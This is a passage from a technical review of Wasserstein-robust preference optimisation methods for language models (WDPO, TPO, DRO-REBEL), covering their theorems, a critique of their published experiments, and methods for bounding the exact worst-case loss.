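The bracketed expression with the logarithms is a margin, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$ and the current policy as the reference. Training fits this margin to the difference in scores, so it uses how much better one response is as well as which is better.

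A squared loss has the same curvature at every margin, so the constant $2/\eta^2$ replaces $\gamma$. The replacement matters little when $\beta=0.1$ and $B=1$, because the DPO loss then keeps at least 96% of its maximum curvature. With the same $\beta$ but $B=20$, its minimum curvature is about 1/750 of its maximum.

Sahu and Wells first prove the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate as for WDPO, with the grid argument included. They then prove that the squared parameter error is at most of order

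$$\frac{\eta^2K_g^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac dn,\qquad K_g=\frac{8B}{\eta}+2F,$$

apart from logarithms, where $F$ limits the length of the reward function's weight vector. The parameter error therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as in non-robust training.

The improvement comes from comparing gradients instead of losses. If the curvature is 1, an error of 0.0001 can move the minimiser by 0.014 when it is in the loss, but by only 0.0001 when it is in the gradient. Xu and colleagues could not compare gradients, because the gradient of a maximum over distributions is not the maximum of the gradients, and they left a better rate as an open question. Sahu and Wells select one worst replacement for each comparison at each transport penalty weight, and use the gradient at that replacement.

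This selection requires several regularity conditions beyond coverage in every round:

- Closed and bounded subsets of the data space must be compact.
- It must be possible to choose the worst replacements and the minimisers in a measurable way, so that their averages make sense.
- The optimal transport price must lie in a bounded interval.
- The gradients must satisfy a Hölder condition, which controls how quickly they can vary with the price.

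Sahu and Wells are inconsistent about whether the $d/n$ rate holds for WDPO. In their introduction, they state that the same machinery "yields" the rate for WDPO, but in their discussion and conclusion they present this as a conjecture that depends on verifying strong convexity and the covering conditions for the DPO loss. Their detailed proofs concern REBEL losses, so the WDPO rate is best treated as a conjecture.

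The proof by Xu and colleagues already establishes strong convexity under coverage, but controlling the gradients is harder. In the running example, the best replacement jumps almost 4 units further away as the transport penalty falls past 0.25. The gradient with respect to the policy jumps too, from a weak push towards a larger margin to a push about 46 times as strong towards a smaller one. In a varied dataset, different comparisons would make this jump at different penalties, which might smooth the average gradient enough, but a proof for WDPO would have to establish this.

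### TPO's theorem

Jian and Yang prove that, for policies log-linear in features of the prompt embedding and the response, the parameter error shrinks like $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. The bound depends explicitly on the number of features. Because the transport penalty is fixed, the proof does not have to control the error over all penalties.

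Their coverage assumption is narrower than WDPO's. For each policy and each permitted set of group weights, it applies only to the worst perturbations of the training population's prompts, not to every distribution in the ball.

The smallest group sets the data requirement. With the earlier constants, features of length at most 1, six groups and a label radius of 0.1, the bound becomes informative when the smallest group has about 43 million comparisons. If that group makes up 3% of the data, the whole dataset needs about 1.4 billion comparisons. Both figures leave out the term that depends on the number of features.

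The theorem covers the dual objective with a fixed multiplier, assuming that the inner search finds the exact maximum and has no distance limit. In training, TPO uses a $K$-step search with a distance limit. The proof would probably extend to the distance limit, because a maximum over a smaller set of convex functions is still convex. It doesn't extend to the $K$-step search, whose end point depends on the policy and need not be a maximum, so the resulting loss need not be convex in the policy's parameters.

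More data would not correct the error from fixing the dual multiplier either. In the earlier family of policies, adding copies of the same comparison would leave the minimum for the fixed multiplier at a margin of 4, while the exact minimum is at 3.04.

### From the surrogate's minimiser to the exact one

For log-linear policies, the bound on the gap can provide the link missing from WDPO's theorem. At order 2, with Euclidean distance between feature differences and no label flips, the gap lies between 0 and $L^2\rho^2/8$. The slope $L$ is at most $2\beta B$, so the gap is at most $\beta^2B^2\rho^2/2$ for every permitted policy.

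Let $S$ be the DPO loss plus the gradient-norm penalty, with minimiser $\theta^S$, and let $W$ be the exact worst case on the same data. Then

$$W(\theta^S)\le S(\theta^S)+\frac{\beta^2B^2\rho^2}{2}\le S(\theta^W)+\frac{\beta^2B^2\rho^2}{2}\le W(\theta^W)+\frac{\beta^2B^2\rho^2}{2}.$$

The first inequality uses the upper limit on the gap, the second holds because $\theta^S$ minimises $S$, and the third holds because the surrogate never exceeds the exact worst case. Therefore, even without a coverage assumption, the policy that minimises the surrogate has a worst-case loss within $\beta^2B^2\rho^2/2$ of the best possible.

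In the running example, with $\beta=0.1$, $B=10$ and $\rho=1$, the limit is 0.5. The surrogate pushes the margin to the edge of the permitted set, where the margin is 4 if the reference policy lies at the opposite edge. The exact worst case at that margin is 0.270, only 0.024 above its minimum of 0.246.

With coverage, strong convexity turns the excess loss into a distance between parameters:

$$\lVert\theta^S-\theta^W\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\beta B\rho}{\sqrt{\gamma\kappa}}.$$

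For $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the limit on the parameter error is 0.065. An error of that size changes a margin by at most 0.013, while the largest possible margin is 0.4. The penalty makes a provable difference at this radius, because the same argument applied to the plain DPO loss gives a limit of 3.2. That limit is uninformative, since no two permitted policies are more than 2 apart.

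The true error is probably even smaller. When ordinary training has a well-defined minimum, Bartl and colleagues' sensitivity result implies that the difference between the surrogate and exact minimisers should shrink faster than $\rho$.

The derivation requires coverage throughout the ball around the data and enough room for the adversary to make the moves the surrogate assumes. With these constants no such move exceeds 0.015 units, so there is enough room if every feature difference has length at most 1.985. The result concerns the gradient-norm penalty, not the squared penalty in WDPO's training code. For transformers, both the limit on the gap and strong convexity are missing.

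Training must also find the surrogate's global minimum. If it stops at a loss that exceeds this minimum by $\tau$, the squared distance can grow by $2\tau/(\gamma\kappa)$. With the constants above, $\tau = 0.0001$ raises the bound on the distance from 0.065 to 0.91, because the worst-case loss is so flat.

The limit on the distance is informative only for small radii. Combining it with the formula for coverage across the ball shows that $\rho$ must be less than $\sqrt{\kappa_0}/2$, and so less than $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.016 with 4,096 features. The running example has one feature and $\sqrt{\kappa_0}=2$, so $\rho$ must be less than 1, and the example's radius of 1 is too large.

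More data reduces the sampling error but not the surrogate's error. Let $\theta_n^S$ minimise the surrogate on $n$ training comparisons, and let $\varepsilon_n$ be the largest difference between $W_n$ and $W$ over all permitted policies. The same chain of inequalities, with two sampling errors added, gives

$$\lVert\theta_n^S-\theta^W\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4\varepsilon_n+\beta^2B^2\rho^2}{\gamma\kappa}.$$

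The table shows the two contributions separately at a radius of 0.01. The sampling column uses the figures from WDPO's theorem, which are optimistic because they omit the grid correction.

| Comparisons | Limit from sampling error | Limit from surrogate error |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 9.2 | 0.065 |
| 26.6 million | 2.0 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.065 |
| 1 trillion | 0.14 | 0.065 |

Sampling error dominates the table mainly because the slow-rate bound is loose. In ordinary logistic regression with a correct model, the squared parameter error is roughly $d/(n\gamma\kappa)$ or less. If robust training did as well, the two contributions would be equal at $n=d/(\beta B\rho)^2$. With 20 features, that is 20 million comparisons at a radius of 0.01 and 200,000 at a radius of 0.1. Beyond that point, more comparisons would mostly bring the policy closer to the surrogate's minimiser, not to the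 exact problem's minimiser.

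## What the training experiments found

Three research groups have trained language models with Wasserstein surrogates and tested them on preferences or tasks that differ from the training data. WDPO usually beats ordinary DPO in its developers' tests, but a second group found that it helped one small model but not another. Much of the improvement could come from ordinary regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely or moving too far from its starting point.

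### Mixed emotions and mixed objectives

Xu and colleagues designed their first experiment so that they could control the size of the preference shift. They trained a classifier to score text for five emotions, then combined its anger and fear scores into one reward:

$$r_\alpha=\alpha\,r_{\text{anger}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{fear}}.$$

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generated two continuations of the first four tokens of each text, and a Bradley-Terry model with this reward was used to label the preferred one. Training used $\alpha=0.1$, which mostly rewards fear, and testing covered $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A second version of the experiment used the geometric mixture $r_{\text{anger}}^{\alpha}\,r_{\text{fear}}^{1-\alpha}$ as the reward.

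The experiments compared WDPO with DPO and with KLDPO, another robust method from the same authors, which uses a Kullback-Leibler ball. KLDPO gives each preference pair a training weight that grows exponentially with its loss, and a lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the pairs with the highest losses.

DPO earned the most reward when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, and its reward fell as the weight on anger grew. WDPO and KLDPO earned steadier rewards and overtook DPO as the shift increased.

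For the first kind of mixture, this test provides less information than the range of $\alpha$ suggests. The average reward of a fixed set of responses is $\alpha$ times their average anger score plus $(1-\alpha)$ times their average fear score, so each policy's results lie on a straight line determined by those two averages.

A policy that had learnt less would also have a flatter line. Suppose the starting model scores 0.5 on both emotions, and full training raises fear to 0.7 and lowers anger to 0.3. A half-trained policy scores 0.6 and 0.4. At $\alpha=0.1$ the fully trained policy scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58, and at $\alpha=0.9$ it scores lower, 0.34 to 0.42. The published plots omit the starting model, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

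In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. They weighted the two objectives in each pair equally, then scored the trained policies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall rating. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs.

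One of the pairs was correctness and helpfulness, so two of the five measures were also the training objectives. If a robust method did better on these two, the likely reason is that DPO overfitted or that its training was less effective for some other reason. Protection against a shift does not explain an advantage on the preferences used for training.

A further test, in the appendix, supports the same conclusion. Models were trained on an equal mixture of honesty and complexity, then evaluated on mixtures ranging from all honesty to all complexity. Both robust methods clearly beat DPO at both ends. Each method's results lie on a straight line, so the robust methods must also have beaten DPO in the middle, where there was no shift.

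### Benchmark scores

The third experiment measured general abilities. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the ones that ArmoRM rated highest and lowest became a training comparison. Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which has six benchmarks. One of them, IFEval, checks whether responses obey instructions that a program can verify, such as length limits. The other five test knowledge and reasoning.

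| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, WDPO, $\rho_o=0.005$ | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1B, WDPO, $\rho_o=0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
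| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, WDPO, $\rho_o=0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

WDPO's gains on the 1B model are small. Its average over the six benchmarks equals DPO's with the lower coefficient. With the higher one, it scores above DPO on 21 of the 39 subtasks, below it on 15 and the same on 3. The fall on GPQA means little, because the questions have four options and guessing would score 0.25.

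The scores have no error bars. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between two models. The 1B gain of 0.04 could easily be chance. The 3B gain of 0.07 is less likely to be chance, although a second training run might give a different result. There is no WDPO result for the 8B model, because the second gradient calculation would have required too much compute.

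KLDPO beat WDPO on IFEval at both model sizes tested with the two methods. KLDPO's adversary cannot change the text of any comparison, so the largest gains in the table don't depend on the Wasserstein distance.

KLDPO's gains over DPO may partly reflect a weak baseline. DPO scored 0.03 on MATH with the 8B model, lower than with the 1B model. When Jian and Yang trained the same 8B model with DPO on different data, it scored 0.195 on MATH and 0.754 on IFEval. KLDPO's scores of 0.22 on MATH and 0.75 on IFEval are close to those results.

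One difference between the two set-ups is that Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, while Jian and Yang set it to 0.1. At 0.01, a margin of 4 requires the two responses' log-ratios to differ by 400, compared with 40 at 0.1, so DPO pushes the policy much further from the reference. *GAW-PO* (2026), which introduces a token-weighted loss, tested DPO at seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002. Average benchmark performance peaked near 0.02 and fell quickly at lower values. The best value depends on the learning rate, which was 20 times higher in the *GAW-PO* runs, so 0.01 was not necessarily too low for Xu and colleagues. If it was too low, almost any restraint on the policy would have improved the scores.

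Their table does include one test of ordinary regularisation, which is early stopping. DPO on the 1B model scored 0.35 on BBH and 0.08 on MATH after two epochs (passes through the training data), and 0.33 and 0.06 after six. They compared the robust methods with the two-epoch version, so WDPO's gains are in addition to those from early stopping. They did not try a larger $\beta$.

### A second comparison of WDPO and DPO

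Jian and Yang ran WDPO themselves as a baseline for TPO. They used the same anger and fear rewards, but trained at $\alpha=0.2$ and measured accuracy, the share of test comparisons on which the policy favours the preferred response. They divided the data into six groups by clustering the text, and tested four shifts:

- **Groups:** the smallest group rises from 3% of the data to a sixth.
- **Prompts:** a synonym replaces at most one word in each prompt.
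- **Preferences:** $\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Combined:** all three changes happen together.

The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, in per cent.

| Test data | Qwen2.5-0.5B: DPO | WDPO | TPO | Llama-3.2-1B: DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
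| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Combined | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

On Qwen, WDPO behaves as a robust method should, scoring 2 points lower than DPO when there is no shift and between 0.9 and 1.9 points higher under each of the four shifts. On Llama, it loses accuracy without becoming more robust. Under the combined shift, the 1.6-point gain on Qwen is larger than the standard deviation across runs for either method (0.9 for DPO and 0.3 for WDPO), but the 0.7-point loss on Llama is no larger than either (0.7 for DPO and 1.3 for WDPO).

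These shifts are mild. A policy trained mostly to prefer fear still matches 83% to 87% of the judgements that mostly favour anger. If the new judges had reversed most of the old judgements, as the users do in the stress example, accuracy would have fallen below 50%. The two rewards probably rank many pairs the same way, for instance because both give low scores to cheerful text.

Jian and Yang also tested each of TPO's three components alone. Under the combined shift on Qwen, the prompt search scored 84.4, the label penalty 83.2 and group reweighting 82.1, compared with 82.6 for DPO and 85.3 for all three together. The prompt search takes a single ascent step, so it acts much like the squared-gradient penalty in WDPO, which had a similar score of 84.2.

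The components don't clearly protect against the shifts they were designed for. When the preferences changed, the prompt search scored 85.0 and the label penalty 83.3. When the group proportions changed, the three components scored within 0.2 points of one another.

Their leaderboard test of WDPO gives a different picture from the original one. The table shows how much the 1B model's score changed when WDPO replaced DPO, in percentage points:

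| Benchmark | Xu and colleagues, $\rho_o=0.01$ | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +4 | −3.4 |
| BBH | +1 | +0.5 |
| MATH | +1 | −0.1 |
| GPQA | −2 | +0.9 |
| MuSR | −1 | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | +2 | −0.6 |

The sign differs on five of the six benchmarks. The training data, $\beta$ and training length also differed, so this isn't an exact replication. But the disagreement suggests that WDPO has no reliable effect on these scores for a model of this size.

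TPO itself did somewhat better on IFEval. On the 8B model it scored between 77.5 and 79.6, depending on the label radius, compared with 75.4 for DPO.

### Training on flipped labels

In another experiment, Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. They switched off TPO's prompt and group components, leaving only the label penalty active.

When labels were reversed at random, rDPO did best, as expected for a method designed to correct random errors. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the comparisons with the largest reward differences were reversed instead, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO did best at high ones. TPO's finite target margin limits how strongly the policy learns the false labels.

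*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) suggests why Dr. DPO might lose its advantage. Dr. DPO's loss gives less weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. If an attacker flips enough related labels, the policy starts to fit the false labels, and the loss then gives less weight to the correct labels that contradict them.

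The researchers chose the settings for each method using clean validation data, which a real victim of poisoning might lack.

### DRO-REBEL

Sahu and Wells compared robust versions of DPO and REBEL. Their Wasserstein version, W-REBEL, borrows the squared-gradient penalty on the input embeddings from WDPO's code. REBEL's loss is a squared error $e^2$, whose gradient is $2e\nabla e$, so the penalised loss is

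$$e^2\big(1+4\rho_o\lVert\nabla e\rVert^2\big).$$

The penalty therefore gives extra weight to comparisons on which small changes to the embeddings would change the error most. The penalty is zero for any comparison the policy fits perfectly, however sensitive the policy is, but an exact adversary could still raise the loss. For a log-linear policy with slope $L$ and unbounded features, the closed form for squared error gives a worst-case loss of $\rho^2L^2$ even when every error is zero.

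A repeat of the emotion and ArmoRM experiments used 64 test prompts for emotion and 128 for ArmoRM. WDPO and KLDPO improved modestly on DPO, and the robust versions of REBEL improved more. Of these, the version based on a chi-squared ball had the steadiest reward across the emotion mixtures.

The third test used HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the models had trained on this data; they had trained on ArmoRM's ratings. A "win" means training moved the policy, relative to the reference, towards the response people preferred. The measure is therefore a form of accuracy and does not involve judging any text the model writes.

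| Method | Llama 1B, wins (%) | Llama 8B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| W-REBEL | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

WDPO scored higher than DPO by 1.4 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger, which is about the size of the reported uncertainties (1.1 to 1.6 points). W-REBEL's advantage over REBEL was somewhat larger, at 2.3 and 1.9 points. According to the caption to these results, every version of REBEL beat every version of DPO, but plain REBEL did worse than KLDPO at both sizes.

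Sahu and Wells call the chi-squared version the most consistent and suggest that it has "a favorable bias-variance trade-off under moderate shift". Its weighting lends this some support. It ignores every comparison whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it, whereas KLDPO's exponential weights can give a few comparisons almost all the influence. At $\tau=0.005$, a comparison with a loss 0.023 higher than another's gets about 100 times the weight. But no experiment measured bias or variance, and the chi-squared version led W-REBEL by only 1.2 and 1.1 points.

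There is also an error in the formula behind the chi-squared version. For losses $\ell_i$ and radius $\rho$, the authors minimise the following over a threshold $u$:

$$u+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-u,0)^2}.$$

At a radius of zero, the printed expression should equal the average loss, but it reduces to $u$, which has no minimum. Under the paper's definition of the chi-squared ball, the factor $2\rho$ should be $1+\rho$. At any radius below 0.5, the printed expression keeps falling without limit as $u$ decreases, so the threshold depends on where the search stops. A good result at such a radius would not show that training against the true chi-squared worst case works well.

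### Robustness or regularisation

In the emotion experiments of Xu and colleagues, only the scoring rule shifts. WDPO's penalty does not match that shift, because it covers small changes to the text but not label flips. Kim and colleagues argue that shifts in the text matter even less when training keeps generating new responses, as in some versions of DPO. It is therefore hard to attribute WDPO's steadier rewards to the protection it was derived to provide.

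If a method works by protecting against shifts, it should help most when there is a shift. Jian and Yang tested TPO against DPO on four models, and their results divide by model family:

| Model | TPO's gain with no shift (points) | Average gain under the four shifts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

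On the Qwen models, most of TPO's benefit appears only under a shift. On the Llama models, the benefit is at least as large without a shift, which suggests that TPO simply trains those models better. The largest gain is on Llama-3.2-3B, where DPO did worse than it did on the smaller Llama model.

The Qwen pattern does not prove that the worst-case objective is responsible, because a half-trained policy can also do worse without a shift and better with one, as in the emotion example. The two explanations are harder to separate because Jian and Yang chose the radii by accuracy on validation data with no shift, as one would tune an ordinary regulariser.

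Methods not designed for robustness can produce similar gains on benchmarks. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on seven reasoning and common-sense benchmarks by 2.8 points. Adding a term that preserves the responses' probability reduced the drop to 1.0 point. DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning raised the model's average by 3.9 points.

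*GAW-PO* includes a control that replaces the method's token weights with random or uniform weights of the same average size. These did worse, so the gain did not come only from weakening the penalty on rejected responses. The WDPO, TPO and DRO-REBEL experiments lack this kind of control, and the closest equivalent among them is the early-stopped version of DPO.

The three groups measured rewards, accuracies and benchmark scores, but did not compare the surrogate's value with the exact worst-case loss. Even if a gain came from robustness to the tested shift, it would not show that the surrogate is close to the exact minimax problem, because a policy can do better under a chosen shift and still have a higher worst-case loss.

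The running example's family of policies, whose margin is twice the slope, shows how. Suppose a test moves every comparison by one unit in the most harmful direction, which uses the whole budget at a radius of 1:

| Margin | Slope | Loss on the test | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.270 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.378 |

The more confident policy has less than half the other policy's loss on this test, but its worst-case loss is 40% higher. Both policies would score 100% on accuracy.

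## How to measure the gap

A developer who has trained a model on a surrogate loss needs a separate measurement of the model's robustness. To get one, the developer can bound the exact worst-case loss from above and below, check how far those bounds still hold for a language model, calibrate the surrogate on a simpler policy, and then run control experiments.

The developer must first choose a transport cost, an order and a radius, and hold out some comparisons from training. The radius should reflect the shift the developer expects. The training coefficient $\rho_o$ is a poor guide to the radius, because the radius it implies shrinks as the model fits its data. WDPO's squared-gradient penalty is $\rho_oG^2$, where $G$ is the root mean square length of the gradient. Its derivative with respect to the policy is $2\rho_oG$ times the derivative of $G$, so it acts like a gradient-norm penalty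 with radius $2\rho_oG$.

### Bracketing the exact worst case

Any distribution in the ball gives a lower bound on the exact worst-case loss, and any transport penalty $\lambda$ gives an upper bound if the search for each comparison's worst replacement is complete. Chu and colleagues obtain this upper bound, known as weak duality, without the conditions that equality requires.

In the running example, moving the whole comparison by one unit gives a lower bound of 0.127, and a dual multiplier of 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.519. The surrogate's value is 0.054, so it underestimates the exact value by between 0.073 and 0.465.

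To raise the lower bound, the developer has to let the adversary split each data point's probability. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) first uses any search method to collect candidate replacements for each data point. A linear program then calculates how much probability to send to each candidate, subject to the shared transport budget. If the candidates in the running example lie 0, 1, 2 and 4 units away, the program reverses a sixteenth of the probability, which gives the earlier lower bound of 0.268.

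The improvement can be large in real networks. On three image classifiers, at order 2, the two-stage method reduced accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points more than the same search moving each image as a whole. On one of them, accuracy under attack fell from 46.7% to 31.4%. Some of this difference came from having more candidates, because the two-stage method also used images found with four times the budget.

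To lower the upper bound, the developer raises the dual multiplier if the mean squared length of the best moves exceeds $\rho^2$, and reduces it if the mean falls short. In the running example, a multiplier of 0.24 gives a best move 4.1 units long, far longer than $\rho$, and a bound of 0.420. At 0.26 the best move is only 0.08 units long and the bound is 0.280. Setting the multiplier slightly too high therefore loosens the bound much less than setting it slightly too low. At 0.25 the upper bound equals the exact value of 0.270, and splitting the probability as before raises the lower bound to the same value.

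*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the exact value from both sides without searching over the dual multiplier. It uses a growth curve for each comparison, which gives the largest rise in loss that a move of each length can cause. The lower bound gives every comparison its own budget, and the upper bound treats every comparison as if it had the steepest curve in the dataset. In the running example, the bounds are 0.268 and 0.270. But if one comparison in 100 has a margin of −4 and the others have a margin of 4, the bounds are 0.326 and 2.042, while the exact value is 0.349. The dual is much tighter here because it searches around each comparison separately.

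### What fails for a language model

The lower bound still works for a transformer, because the developer only has to find replacements, compute their losses and check their total transport cost. The replacements must belong to the data space that the ball covers, so a perturbed embedding that matches no text gives no valid lower bound for a ball defined over real text. Paraphrases and swapped responses are valid candidates for such a ball if the transport cost allows them.

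The upper bound fails because nobody can complete the inner search, and the failure is easy to miss. If the developer uses the same finite list of candidates for both bounds and picks the best dual multiplier, the two numbers will always be equal by linear programming duality, so their agreement gives no information about replacements missing from the list. In the running example, with only the original comparison and the one-unit move on the list, both calculations give 0.127, less than half the exact value.

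Fixing the dual multiplier doesn't help because, as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, a fixed value may be optimal for some radius but far from optimal for the radius of interest. They instead use a first-order estimate, followed by a 20-step search that keeps the whole dataset within the shared perturbation budget.

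Sharing a budget across a dataset takes a lot of computation during training. A less demanding version gives each batch a budget in proportion to its gradient. On five image classifiers, this version left accuracy 0 to 7 points higher than the full search did, so relying on it would have overstated robustness by that much.

The loss that guides the search can matter more. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked leading robust image classifiers at order 2 using three losses. Average accuracy was 79.0% under one, 61.3% under cross-entropy, and 45.5% under a loss that ignores images the network already gets wrong. The last attack was the strongest because its loss left the budget for images the network still classified correctly.

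DPO's gradient nearly vanishes on confident comparisons, so a better search follows the slope of the margin instead of the loss. In the running example, this search reaches a margin of zero after 2 units and a full reversal after 4. The developer can save points along the path as candidates and use the linear program to choose among them. Le and colleagues use a similar method for images. They search for the nearest error, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the boundary to find a closer one. At order 2, this search produced the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks they tested.

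Evaluation should also use a different search from training. Bai and colleagues' 2025 fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 1.2 to 9.7 points, but training and evaluation used the same kind of 20-step search, so some of the gain might reflect resistance to that search alone. A gradient penalty makes this problem more likely, because it flattens the loss where a gradient search starts. One check that takes little compute is to test every model on the replacements found for the others. If the transport cost doesn't depend on the model, these replacements give valid lower bounds for all of them.

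A first-order formula can't replace the missing upper bound. Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a formula for the lowest accuracy an attack could cause, and computing it is far faster than running an attack. But the formula is exact only as the radius shrinks to zero. At a standard radius for image attacks (8/255 per colour value), actual attacks reduced some networks' accuracy below the minimum the formula gave.

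True upper bounds for networks do exist, but they are loose. Chu bounds how far each layer can spread two inputs apart, then combines the bounds across layers. For a normalisation layer on vectors of $n$ numbers, with a small stabilising constant $c$, inputs $t$ apart give outputs at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2/(4n)+c}}$$

apart. With $n=4{,}096$ and $c=0.00001$, a move of 0.01 can become 3.2 after one such layer and 127 after a second, even if the layers between them add nothing. No two outputs of the layer can be more than 128 apart, so after two layers the bound rules out almost nothing. It is so loose because it has to allow for inputs near zero, where normalisation is steepest.

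Certificates for text classifiers can bound the worst-case accuracy but not the worst-case loss. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a certificate that guarantees the same prediction after any change to at most a given number of tokens. This limit applies to each input separately, but it can still give a bound when the adversary's budget is shared across inputs. Suppose a certificate covers 3 changed tokens for every comparison. The adversary must then change at least 4 tokens to reverse the policy's choice, so a shared budget averaging 0.2 tokens per comparison can reverse at most 5% of the choices. The certificate doesn't restrict how large the loss becomes once a choice is reversed.

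*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives certificates for individual modules of a language model. These certificates hold only with a certain probability, and their radius is proportional to the module's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a small change in its input. They don't bound the loss over a Wasserstein ball.

For a language model, the developer can report a proven lower bound and describe the search that produced it. Any figure from the dual is only an estimate. Repeating the search with more steps and new starting points shows whether the estimate is still rising, but even if it has stopped rising, the search may not have found the worst replacements.

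### Calibrating on a log-linear policy

The developer can compute the exact gap for a simpler policy trained on the same data. To do this, the developer freezes the reference model, takes one feature vector for each response, and fits a log-linear policy to those features with the same surrogate. If the features can take any value, a one-dimensional search over $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case, as in the running example. With 60,000 comparisons, 1,000 move lengths per comparison and 40 values of $\lambda$, the search takes 2.4 billion evaluations of a simple formula, which is a small job for a graphics processor.

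The first thing to plot is the gap against the radius and the margin. The table gives the share of the adversary's exact increase in loss that the gradient-norm penalty captures, at order 2 with a slope of 2:

| Margin | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 87% | 70% |
| 2 | 92% | 77% | 42% |
| 4 | 89% | 45% | 14% |
| 8 | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

Only the product of slope and radius matters, so doubling either has the same effect. At a radius of 0.1, the penalty works well up to a margin of 4 and captures almost nothing at 8. A developer whose model has many margins near 8 therefore can't rely on the penalty even at this small radius.

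The second check is whether the surrogate and the exact value rank checkpoints in the same order. For example, four policies from the earlier family, whose margin is twice the slope, can serve as checkpoints with margins of 2, 3.04, 4 and 6. At a radius of 0.1 the two rankings are identical. At a radius of 1 they agree on only two of the six pairs, and the checkpoint that the surrogate ranks best has the highest exact worst-case loss. If the rankings disagree like this in calibration, the developer shouldn't use the surrogate to choose a checkpoint at that radius.

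Worst-case accuracy has to be measured separately from worst-case loss, because the two can rank models differently. Le and colleagues prove that the rankings always agree only if the loss, apart from a constant for each label, is the same for all correct answers and higher by a fixed amount for all errors. Neither logistic loss nor DPO loss meets this condition. Le and colleagues also compared two image classifiers and found that the one with higher accuracy under attack had the higher cross-entropy loss at every order they tested.

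A policy can have a lower worst-case error rate than another but a higher worst-case loss. In the running example, the policy makes an error only after losing 4 units of margin, which takes a move of 2 units, so at a radius of 1 the adversary can cause errors on 25% of the probability. A policy with a margin of 1 and a slope of 0.4 needs a move of 2.5 units, which limits errors to 16% at the same radius. Yet its exact worst-case loss is 0.437, compared with 0.270 for the running example. A developer's choice between them would depend on whether they care about the loss or about how often the policy picks the wrong response.

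Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the surrogate works on the full model, because a transformer's margin can be nonlinear. Poor calibration is more informative because it means the surrogate has failed on the easiest version of the problem.

### Separating robustness from regularisation

A model's robustness may come from ordinary regularisation even if its bracket is good. Four control experiments can test this. Each should have the same validation data and number of trial settings as the robust method, and several training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, detecting a true 1-point difference 80% of the time takes about 16 runs of each method.

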